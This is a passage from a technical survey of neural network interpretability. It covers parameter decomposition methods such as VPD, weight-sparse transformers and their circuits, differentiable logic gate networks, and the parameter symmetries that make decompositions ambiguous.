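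The rule would also let researchers combine explanations of single texts into explanations of whole behaviours, and eventually into one of the entire network. Kästner and Crook require this recomposition step of any decomposition. Suppose a researcher explains the output on one text with the pieces in a set S₁, and the output on another with the pieces in a set S₂. If the rule holds, a network built from all the pieces in S₁ and S₂ still gives the right output on both texts.

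There are too many combinations to check them all. If a network has about 10,000 subcomponents and 200 are needed for a token, there are 2^9,800 ways to keep or remove the rest, not counting partial removal. VPD tries some combinations at random and finds others with an adversary, a search procedure that adjusts the multipliers step by step, within the permitted range, to damage the output as much as possible.

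### From toy models to language models

The first method in this line was attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact might occupy many neurons in several layers, but a single piece of the full list of parameters could contain all of it. Removing that piece should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

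APD estimated how much each piece mattered on a given input, kept a fixed number of the highest-ranked, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. It had no separate rule about removing pieces in any combination. It worked on small networks designed to have known parts, but each piece had as many numbers as the whole network. For a network the size of GPT-2 Small, 10,000 pieces would contain more than a trillion numbers.

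*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these pieces with rank-one subcomponents. A matrix linking 768 inputs to 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it can be stored as only 3,840 numbers. The paper's method, SPD, also introduced the causal-importance function and the random removal of unneeded pieces, so researchers no longer had to guess in advance how many pieces an input needs.

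One test used a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions, much like the three-feature example. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the five feature directions almost perfectly, and the rest shrank to almost zero. APD had also found the directions, but its pieces were about 10% too short.

A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. As the view predicts, SPD split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function, each spread over many neurons. APD had also divided the weights leading out of the neurons into about 100 pieces, but SPD treated those weights as a single part that every input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the APD result was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. They had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect, so even in a toy network a plausible decomposition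 can be an artefact of the method's settings.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of these in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport. After the edit for golf, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer, so the edit had removed the link in one direction only. Because the decomposition was based on two sentences, it provides little evidence about what the same subcomponents do elsewhere.

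### VPD on a whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues then used VPD on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed every weight matrix except the embedding and unembedding matrices, which left 24 matrices with about 28 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were needed for each token.

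The first of these figures is only a limit the researchers chose. The second is more informative because it hardly depends on that limit. In four runs with half to four times the main run's capacity, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, whereas transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all the capacity they had. VPD therefore seems to avoid feature splitting, and the model rather than the researcher seems to determine the number of pieces.

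The 205 subcomponents needed to describe what happens at one token contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million. Describing the whole model requires all 9,972 subcomponents, which take between 15 and 38 million numbers to write down, so the decomposition reorganises the weights without clearly compressing them. This fits the argument that a network can be decomposed into parts even if it is hard to compress.

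The model keeps more or less of its ability depending on which pieces remain. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss with those pieces and converted it into the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents scaled down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
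| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every subcomponent multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% figure shows that the subcomponents together contain nearly everything in the weights, with little left over in Δ, but it doesn't test whether any of them can be removed. The 27% figure does, and it shows that scaling down supposedly unneeded subcomponents at random makes the model noticeably worse. The rows from 12% down to 8% matter most to someone who wants a short explanation, because only the subcomponents that would appear in one are kept. With the 205 subcomponents that an average token supposedly needs, the model is about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training, and its perplexity is about 26% higher than that of the fully trained original.

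For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers a similar share while replacing the weight matrices in every layer of its model, but the comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size and training. VPD also reproduced the output better than transcoders did with few active pieces. When the researchers trained both for the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it performed better when test conditions differed from training conditions.

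A more serious weakness appears when the adversary searches for the worst combination of supposedly unneeded pieces to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as a divergence between the predictions of the original and altered models, which is 0 if they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave each of the 50,277 possible tokens an equal chance would score below 11, so at 320 steps the altered model confidently predicts the wrong tokens. The decomposition therefore does not strictly meet the third requirement.

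Bushnaq and colleagues respond that strict compliance may be too demanding. Unused circuits add a little random interference, and an adversary can choose removals that make this interference accumulate until it overwhelms the output, even though no researcher would ever remove that combination. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people are likely to make. But they don't know how much robustness explanations need before they can be combined, and they expect that better training could achieve substantially more than VPD has so far.

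### What the pieces do

Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. One in the second layer's attention module responds to the word "it", another to words such as "and", "or" and "but". In a more systematic test, a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't activate a subcomponent from several that did. When the researchers ignored very small values of g, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders.

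The attention modules provide the best evidence that the parts differ from the architecture's own units. Like many language models, this one attends strongly to the previous token. VPD found a pair of subcomponents that spans the attention heads and is active on nearly every token. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown a substantial amount of it. A researcher studying the heads one at a time would assign the previous-token behaviour to a single head.

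Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model finished emoticons such as ":)" with the letter "o" instead. The edit worked, but they had picked an easy case. Conventional retraining of the same matrix on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. With only ten examples, retraining had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general.

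*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) describes an approach that needs less compute. It decomposes only the mechanisms the network uses on a chosen set of inputs and assigns everything else to one large catch-all component per matrix. Training also includes ordinary text, with the catch-all components left on, so that the extracted subcomponents interfere as little as possible with how the network processes that text.

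They first extracted the subcomponents that the four-layer model uses to predict CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model containing only these stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but its predictions collapsed on every other language they tried. They could not remove CSS from the model by deleting all 1,638, because the model also uses many of them on other text.

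Their second experiment used a 12-layer model, about the size of GPT-2 Small, that had memorised the endings of two conventional lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents involved in predicting these endings. Deleting the ones specific to these lines stopped the model from predicting the two endings and left its other predictions almost unchanged. They then took two pairs of subcomponents and swapped the output directions within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts.

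The swap is the strongest result in this line of work, because the training had not rewarded anything like it. If the pieces had merely reproduced the right outputs, we would not expect them to work when rewired. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only the two pairs, so they did not pick a success from many failures. But they caution that short memorised phrases are easier to edit than general knowledge. A network may also have backup mechanisms for the same task, which the catch-all pieces could hide.

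### A challenge from larger models

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD in spring 2026, they wrote that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) report less encouraging results in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models and repeated the intruder test, in which guessing scores 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 Small, but only 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, which have about 2 and 8 billion parameters. Deleting the VPD pieces most closely linked to a feature of the activations was no more selective than deleting random pieces.

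Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone do not determine which of many possible decompositions is right, and that the activations can supply the missing information. Their method ties each subcomponent to a feature that also helps to reconstruct the activations, and training checks the output of the matrix instead of that of the whole model. The method scored 0.57 on Qwen-3-8B, and deletions were 6.7 times as selective as random ones. A transcoder is a special case of this method, so weight-based and activation-based methods are less opposed than the critics of sparse autoencoders suggest.

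These figures compare a new method with VPD one matrix at a time. VPD's inventors had tuned it for a different model, so it might do better with more careful tuning. The new method also drops the requirement that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, because that requirement gave mixed or negative results. Its pieces are therefore easier to read but less protected against the lookup-table problem.

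### Whether the neurons were good enough after all

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, question whether finding circuits requires units other than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They looked for the smallest set of units that preserved the model's preference for the right verb when they fixed all other units at their average values. They also checked that the preference vanished when they fixed the chosen units instead.

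About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, a set as small as the one sparse autoencoder features gave. Arora and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons favoured the autoencoders because researchers measured the output of each block, where the contributions of thousands of neurons are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders.

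They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons, selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

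This result fits the readable neurons that Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap reported. It contradicts the claim that neurons are the wrong units, but supports the broader claim that networks have parts. However, it is limited to single behaviours. A neuron can have a clear role in verb agreement and an unrelated one in another task, so a small circuit does not show that its neurons are free of superposition. The circuits also do not divide the attention modules, where VPD found parts that cut across the architecture. Arora and colleagues admit that 257 neurons for one question are still too many for a person to interpret easily.

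### The assumption that the parts exist

None of these methods proves that a real network has the kind of parts it is designed to find. Braun and colleagues describe their goal as finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". Bushnaq and colleagues write in a footnote that anyone who treats subcomponents as the true mechanisms must first "accept philosophically that such mechanisms can be said to exist" outside toy models.

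Training for sparse pieces tends to produce sparse pieces, so their sparsity is weak evidence for the assumption. Results that the training did not reward are stronger evidence, and both the steady number of subcomponents and the successful swap support the view that the parts are real. Separate runs, however, agreed only partly. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when two full decompositions of the four-layer model started from different random values, their best-matching subcomponents had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. Some of that difference may be harmless, since several subcomponents that always work together can divide the same job in different ways. But it may also mean that the weights do not determine a single decomposition, and parameter symmetries add to that doubt.

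Even a correct list of parts would not fully explain the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given text, but they cannot calculate the model's output from those traces. To do that, they would also need to know how the subcomponents combine inside each nonlinear neuron, which they have only begun to study.

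## The view that networks must be trained to come apart

Researchers who use parameter decomposition look for parts in an already trained network. Others would rather change the training. Ordinary training rewards only correct outputs, so it doesn't favour keeping unrelated computations in separate places or giving each neuron a single function. If that is why networks are hard to interpret, training that also favours separation should produce networks that are easier to decompose.

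Some versions of this idea penalise connections between groups of neurons so that modules form, and others replace the usual neuron with a unit that is easier to analyse, as in bilinear layers and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. The version with the most detailed results limits the network to a small number of nonzero weights. Superposition uses many weights, because a feature spread over 50 neurons needs at least 50 weights to write it and more to read it back. Under this limit, the network does better to keep each feature in one neuron or a few.

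### Training with almost every weight at zero

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* in November 2025. They trained transformers similar in design to GPT-2 on Python code, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

Each training step begins with an ordinary update of all the weights. The program then keeps a fraction of the weights in each matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the fraction is half and a matrix contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and −0.05 after an update, it becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough to be kept. The fraction starts at 100% and usually shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero.

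The models also keep at most a quarter of the activations at each point. One component, a table of which token tends to follow which, stays dense. Its meaning is obvious, and without it the model would have to use scarce weights to memorise common pairs.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to test whether these models were easier to decompose. Each task is a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to choose whether "+=" or ".add" should follow a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a string or a set.

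For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and reads or writes of one number in the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. A search procedure gives every node a switch and adjusts the switches to lower the sum of the task's loss and a penalty on the number of nodes left on. Nodes that are off stay fixed at their average activation over the training text.

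The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Some of that difference comes from how edges are defined, since almost every possible connection in a dense model counts as one. The researchers also tested whether the models needed these circuits. When they removed only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed.

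### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw completely. Its first layer contains two useful neurons. One detects opening quotation marks and is positive on both single and double marks. The other distinguishes the two types and is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.

An attention head in a later layer then uses this information to predict the closing mark. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies back an average of their values, weighted towards the best matches. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the quote type supplies the value. The query at the end of the string is constant, so the head always attends most to quotation marks. If the mark is double, the head outputs a positive number, which raises the score of a closing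 double mark. A single mark produces a negative number, which has the opposite effect.

Together, the two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have traced this circuit from the edges alone, without knowing the task in advance. However, some of its nodes do not keep the same meaning across the full range of training text.

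### A circuit that counts brackets, badly

In a second task, the model has to end a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. The circuit has three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a bracket detector.
2. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and averages the detector, so its output is proportional to the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens.
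3. A second head compares this average with a threshold. Above the threshold, it raises the score of a double closing bracket.

The second step measures the density of opening brackets rather than the depth of nesting, and on unusual inputs the two don't match. In an invented example, a nested list with two opening brackets in its first 10 tokens averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list reaches 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the circuit should mistake it for a flat list. Stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should make the circuit mistake that list for a nested one.

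Both mistakes occurred in the full model, with no nodes removed. This is better evidence than the circuit's size, because the prediction concerned inputs that were not used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may use the same averaging trick, although a different mechanism could have the same weakness.

The diagram of this circuit simplifies the model. It has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but only after the researchers removed redundant components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels it shows have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the diagram have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They interpreted three circuits this way, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

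### More room for the same number of weights

Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same could improve both circuit size and predictions. The wider model has more neurons and larger weight matrices, but almost all the added entries are zero.

This helps partly because each neuron has fewer connections to explain, and partly because a nonzero weight's position carries information as well as its value. Specifying the positions of 1 million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million possible positions, and about 8.1 million bits if there are 100 million. The wider model can therefore express more with the same number of nonzero weights, so its neurons don't have to share jobs as much. A network with many parameters isn't necessarily hard to read if most of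 them are zero.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a newer language model that limits neuron activity instead, so that only the few most active neurons in each block pass on their activations. Its main version scored 0.866 on an automated measure of neuron interpretability. The model's loss followed a power law in width and sparsity, which implies that a moderate increase in width makes up for extreme sparsity. This agrees with the OpenAI finding, although having few active neurons is different from having few connections. In OpenAI's experiments, some activation sparsity helped on top of weight sparsity, but too much worsened the trade-off between ability and readability.

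Reducing the number of weights also didn't make the circuits more digital. Gao and colleagues tried restricting each node's activation to one of two values, as in a logic gate. Many circuits still worked, and widening the model at a fixed number of nonzero weights generally helped, though the results were noisy. But at a fixed width, models with fewer nonzero weights tended to perform worse under this restriction. The bracket circuit illustrates a possible reason. One number in it has to indicate whether the model is outside a list, in a flat list or in a nested one, which takes more than two values. A small circuit can make up for its size by using finer distinctions in activation strength, and these also need explaining.

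### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the method on models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes rather than edges, so the advantage is not due only to the OpenAI team's choice of measure.

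Drori then gave the pruning procedure a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. No model had learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Given enough nodes to choose from, pruning can apparently assemble a circuit for behaviour that the model doesn't have.

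The circuits for real tasks had related faults. One node was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned one. Another task required "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The two people always differed in gender in the pruning examples, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it was not relying on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

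One problem is that removing nodes changes the conditions in which the others work. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Removing most nodes makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies it more, and a weak contribution towards the right answer becomes decisive. When Drori kept the scale at its original value, the circuits had to be much larger. This correction made the pronoun circuits generalise better in one model and worse in another.

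Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but concedes that OpenAI's method of fixing them at their averages may be more faithful. With that method, the pronoun circuit would have needed around 100 nodes. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar problems and recommended removing random or adversarial selections of the unneeded nodes, the rule VPD uses. Drori criticises pruning, not sparse training, and the criticism does not affect the bracket prediction, which held in the whole model. It does mean that the sixteenfold figure needs to be measured again with a stricter test.

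### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also test a weight without choosing a task or pruning anything. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could predict when a single weight matters.

They set the weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text and noted the tokens where its predictions changed most. A language model looked at these tokens in context and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". Each rule then faced a test. Let L₀ be the normal loss, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight present only where the rule f applies. The recovery of the rule is

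recovery = (L₁ − L_f) / (L₁ − L₀)

If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.75. The inverse is the same measure with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it applies to no more than half of all tokens, which excludes rules that would pass by covering nearly every token. A rule that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5 on both measures and fail.

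The rule about "import" and "from" had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0% for a weight in the OpenAI model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights from the neuron blocks of four models and rescored the winning rules on new text. The strictest count includes only weights whose rules passed reliably across ten fresh samples.

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
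|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the strict rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. The other columns show that a looser test can easily overstate a dense model's results. The pass rate of Drori's dense model fell by only about a third on new text, but by almost nine-tenths when rules had to pass reliably on ten samples.

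Studying a neuron's individual input weights can also reveal more than studying the neuron as a whole. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speaking. Some of its weights activate it on words like "said" and "whispered", while others suppress it on "thought" and "believed", which might otherwise activate it.

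Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the better model and 90% in the other fail the strict test. Some fail because the rules are limited to Python functions that use only nearby tokens, which can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight involved in closing quotes scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight. Stronger language models found more rules, and the choice of model changed the basic pass rates by up to 30 percentage points. The true share of weights with a simple condition of use is therefore probably higher than 15%.

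Other weights fail because they affect the output so little that measurement noise swamps the effect. But noise can't explain most of the failures, because only about a quarter of the weights with large effects pass. The large-effect weights that fail may have several unrelated uses, or a use that makes sense only together with other weights. The test cannot distinguish these cases from ones where a rule exists but the language model failed to find it. Even when a weight passes, its rule describes only when the weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

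Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of all parameters have an explanation. With about 99% of the weights at zero, this would be nearly true even if nobody understood any of the others. The zeros are useful instead because each one rules out a direct interaction between two units, like the zeros in Simon's table of heat flows, so a researcher tracing a circuit can ignore that connection.

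### What readability costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this comes from the hardware, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

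The OpenAI team also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than even GPT-2 Small has. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed the cost and this limit as unsolved. The team never proposed the method as a way to build leading models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of its members describes having to train a new model as a drawback, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

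The team hopes instead to learn about dense models. Sparse models as capable as GPT-3 might contain recurring patterns that researchers could look for elsewhere. The team also tried connecting the two kinds of model with bridges, small maps that translate a dense model's activations into a sparse model's, and back, at every layer. They trained the sparse model so that a computation could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

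In one experiment, researchers gave the models text with an opening double quote, changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to indicate a single quote, and used a bridge to translate that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model predict a colon at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. These two edits in a four-layer model show that a bridge can transfer a feature, but they are not enough to show that the sparse circuit explains how the dense model computes.

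Arora and colleagues found verb-agreement circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. These circuits suggest that dense models already have usable parts, which weakens the case for training networks specifically to be decomposable. The circuits are larger than those in the models OpenAI trained for this purpose, and their neurons are densely connected, but Llama 3.1 8B is far more capable than those models and needed no retraining.

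### Networks made of logic gates

A more radical proposal is to use no weights at all. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) trained networks in which every unit is a logic gate with two inputs and an output of 0 or 1. There are 16 possible gates of this kind, including AND, OR and XOR. The wiring is random and fixed, so training only determines which gate goes in each position.

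Gradient descent can't adjust a choice between separate options, so the method makes the choice gradual during training. Signals can take any value between 0 and 1, AND becomes a·b, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each unit starts as a mixture of all 16 gates:

output = p₁g₁(a, b) + p₂g₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆g₁₆(a, b)

The g's are the gates and the p's are probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the probabilities, and most units settle on one gate. At the end, the program keeps only the most probable gate in each unit. For handwritten digits, this step changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Each image category has its own group of output gates, and the finished network picks the category whose group outputs the most 1s.

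*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne et al., 2024) added a design for images that applies the same small trees of gates at every position.

| Task | Version | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-1, a small logic puzzle | 2022 | 144 | 100% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 2022 | 48,000 | 97.7% |
| MNIST | 2022 | 384,000 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 2024 | 1.27 million | 99.35% |
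| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | 2022 | 5.12 million | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | 61 million | 86.3% |

These networks remove two of the four obstacles outright. They have no continuous weights, and no unit has more than two inputs, so a four-row table fully describes any gate. A single gate can compute XOR, which took two ReLU neurons and an output.

A network of millions of logic gates is still not readable in the way that a single gate is. A gate in the sixth layer can depend on 64 of the network's inputs, and a table listing its output for every combination of them would have 2⁶⁴ rows. A computer processor contains far more gates, but engineers build narrow interfaces into it. A logic gate network is wired at random and lacks these interfaces, so it is as flat as an ordinary network even though its connections are sparse.

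In a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with 12,000 gates per layer, the most common gates in the last layer were XOR and its negation, which are hard to decompose because their two inputs can't be considered separately. Only the final count is easy to take apart, because each output gate adds either 0 or 1 to its category's score. The 2024 design has 61 million gates, but it repeats its trees across the image, so a reader has far fewer distinct trees to study. The reader still has to work out what those trees do in combination.

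In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, Yue and Jha (2024) used training to choose both the gates and the connections in small logic networks. On 20 classification tasks with tabular data, these networks were about as accurate as ordinary neural networks, and the researchers could extract logical rules directly from them.

Discrete gates also allow a computer to prove properties of a network that no person has read. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) translated networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates into logical formulas. A solver then searched for two people who differed only in, for example, gender or ethnicity and to whom the network confidently gave different answers. If no such pair exists, the solver proves it. This worked for most of their networks, but on one dataset the search exceeded its eight-hour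 limit once layers had more than 100 gates.

These networks are harder to train than ordinary ones. In the original design, the signal used to adjust the gates shrinks to between a tenth and a fifth of its size at every gate it passes back through, so less than a ten-thousandth of it remains after six layers. The 2024 version eased this by starting each gate with an output that nearly copies one of its inputs, which made 15 trainable layers possible. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to how the method represents a gate, and a new representation needed 8.5 times fewer training steps.

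The accuracy gap between logic networks and ordinary ones has not closed. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) describes the logic network as "easier to trust but harder to improve", because on several datasets adding gates doesn't reliably help. Suh and Jha trained logic networks to imitate ordinary ones. This improved accuracy by up to 15%, and the logic networks occasionally beat the networks they imitated, but the benefit varied between datasets.

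*How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026) describes a method that keeps ordinary training and adds the logic afterwards. The method replaces every block of a trained attention network, including the attention itself, with a small logic circuit. This is possible because the data for one task use only a small part of the network. Each circuit receives the imperfect outputs of the one before it, so errors can build up from layer to layer. The result is a readable substitute for the network on one task, but a small circuit cannot hold everything the large network computes.

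## Do surplus parameters hide the structure or leave it undetermined?

Surplus parameters create two problems for decomposing a network. First, many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, so the weights that training produces are partly accidental. Second, even for one fixed set of weights, several explanations may fit equally well. If only the first problem is serious, the network has a structure that researchers could uncover by separating it from the accidental features of the weights. But there may be no single structure to uncover if the second problem is serious too.

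### Changing the weights without changing the function

A parameter symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the network's function exactly the same. Networks with ReLU neurons have at least four kinds:

- Permutation: two neurons in a layer swap places, along with all their weights. The number of ways to order the 3,072 neurons in one block of GPT-2 Small has more than 9,000 digits.
- Scaling: a neuron's input weights and bias grow by some positive factor, and its output weights shrink by the same factor. Nothing changes, because ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z).
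- Duplication: two copies replace a neuron, with output weights that add up to the original's.
- Cancelling groups: extra neurons join the layer, but their contributions to the next layer always add up to zero.

The two-neuron XOR network, whose output is h1 − 2·h2, is small enough to try these on. First split h1 into two copies, g1 and g2, with output weights 0.4 and 0.6. Then multiply the input weights of g2 by 3 and divide its output weight by 3. Finally, add two identical neurons, k1 and k2, with output weights 5 and −5:

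g1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

g2 = ReLU(3x1 + 3x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

k1 = k2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

output = 0.4·g1 + 0.2·g2 − 2·h2 + 5·k1 − 5·k2

| x1 | x2 | g1 | g2 | h2 | k1 | k2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network now has 21 parameters instead of nine, but it gives the same output as before for every pair of numbers, including these four inputs. Someone who saw only this version could easily misread it. On these four inputs, k1 is active only when x1 is on and x2 is off, which is half of a textbook method for computing XOR. Ablating k1 alone changes the output for that input from 1 to −4, which makes k1 look vital, but ablating k1 and k2 together leaves the output unchanged.

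*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists further symmetries in transformers by component. An attention head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products, so multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix has no effect if a matching change to the key weights cancels it. In GPT-2 Small, queries and keys are 64 numbers long, so this matrix has 4,096 entries, which can take almost any values. The head's value and output weights allow the same kind of change, with another 4,096 entries. Over the model's 144 heads, that makes about 1.2 million independent ways to change the weights with no effect. Researchers easily avoid this ambiguity by studying the products of the weight matrices instead of the separate matrices.

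Other symmetries exist only for particular weights, which makes them harder to spot. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) describe several in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. A neuron in a later layer never activates if its weights and bias are all negative, because the ReLUs before it never output a negative number. Small changes to its weights then do nothing. Likewise, if two neurons in consecutive layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect.

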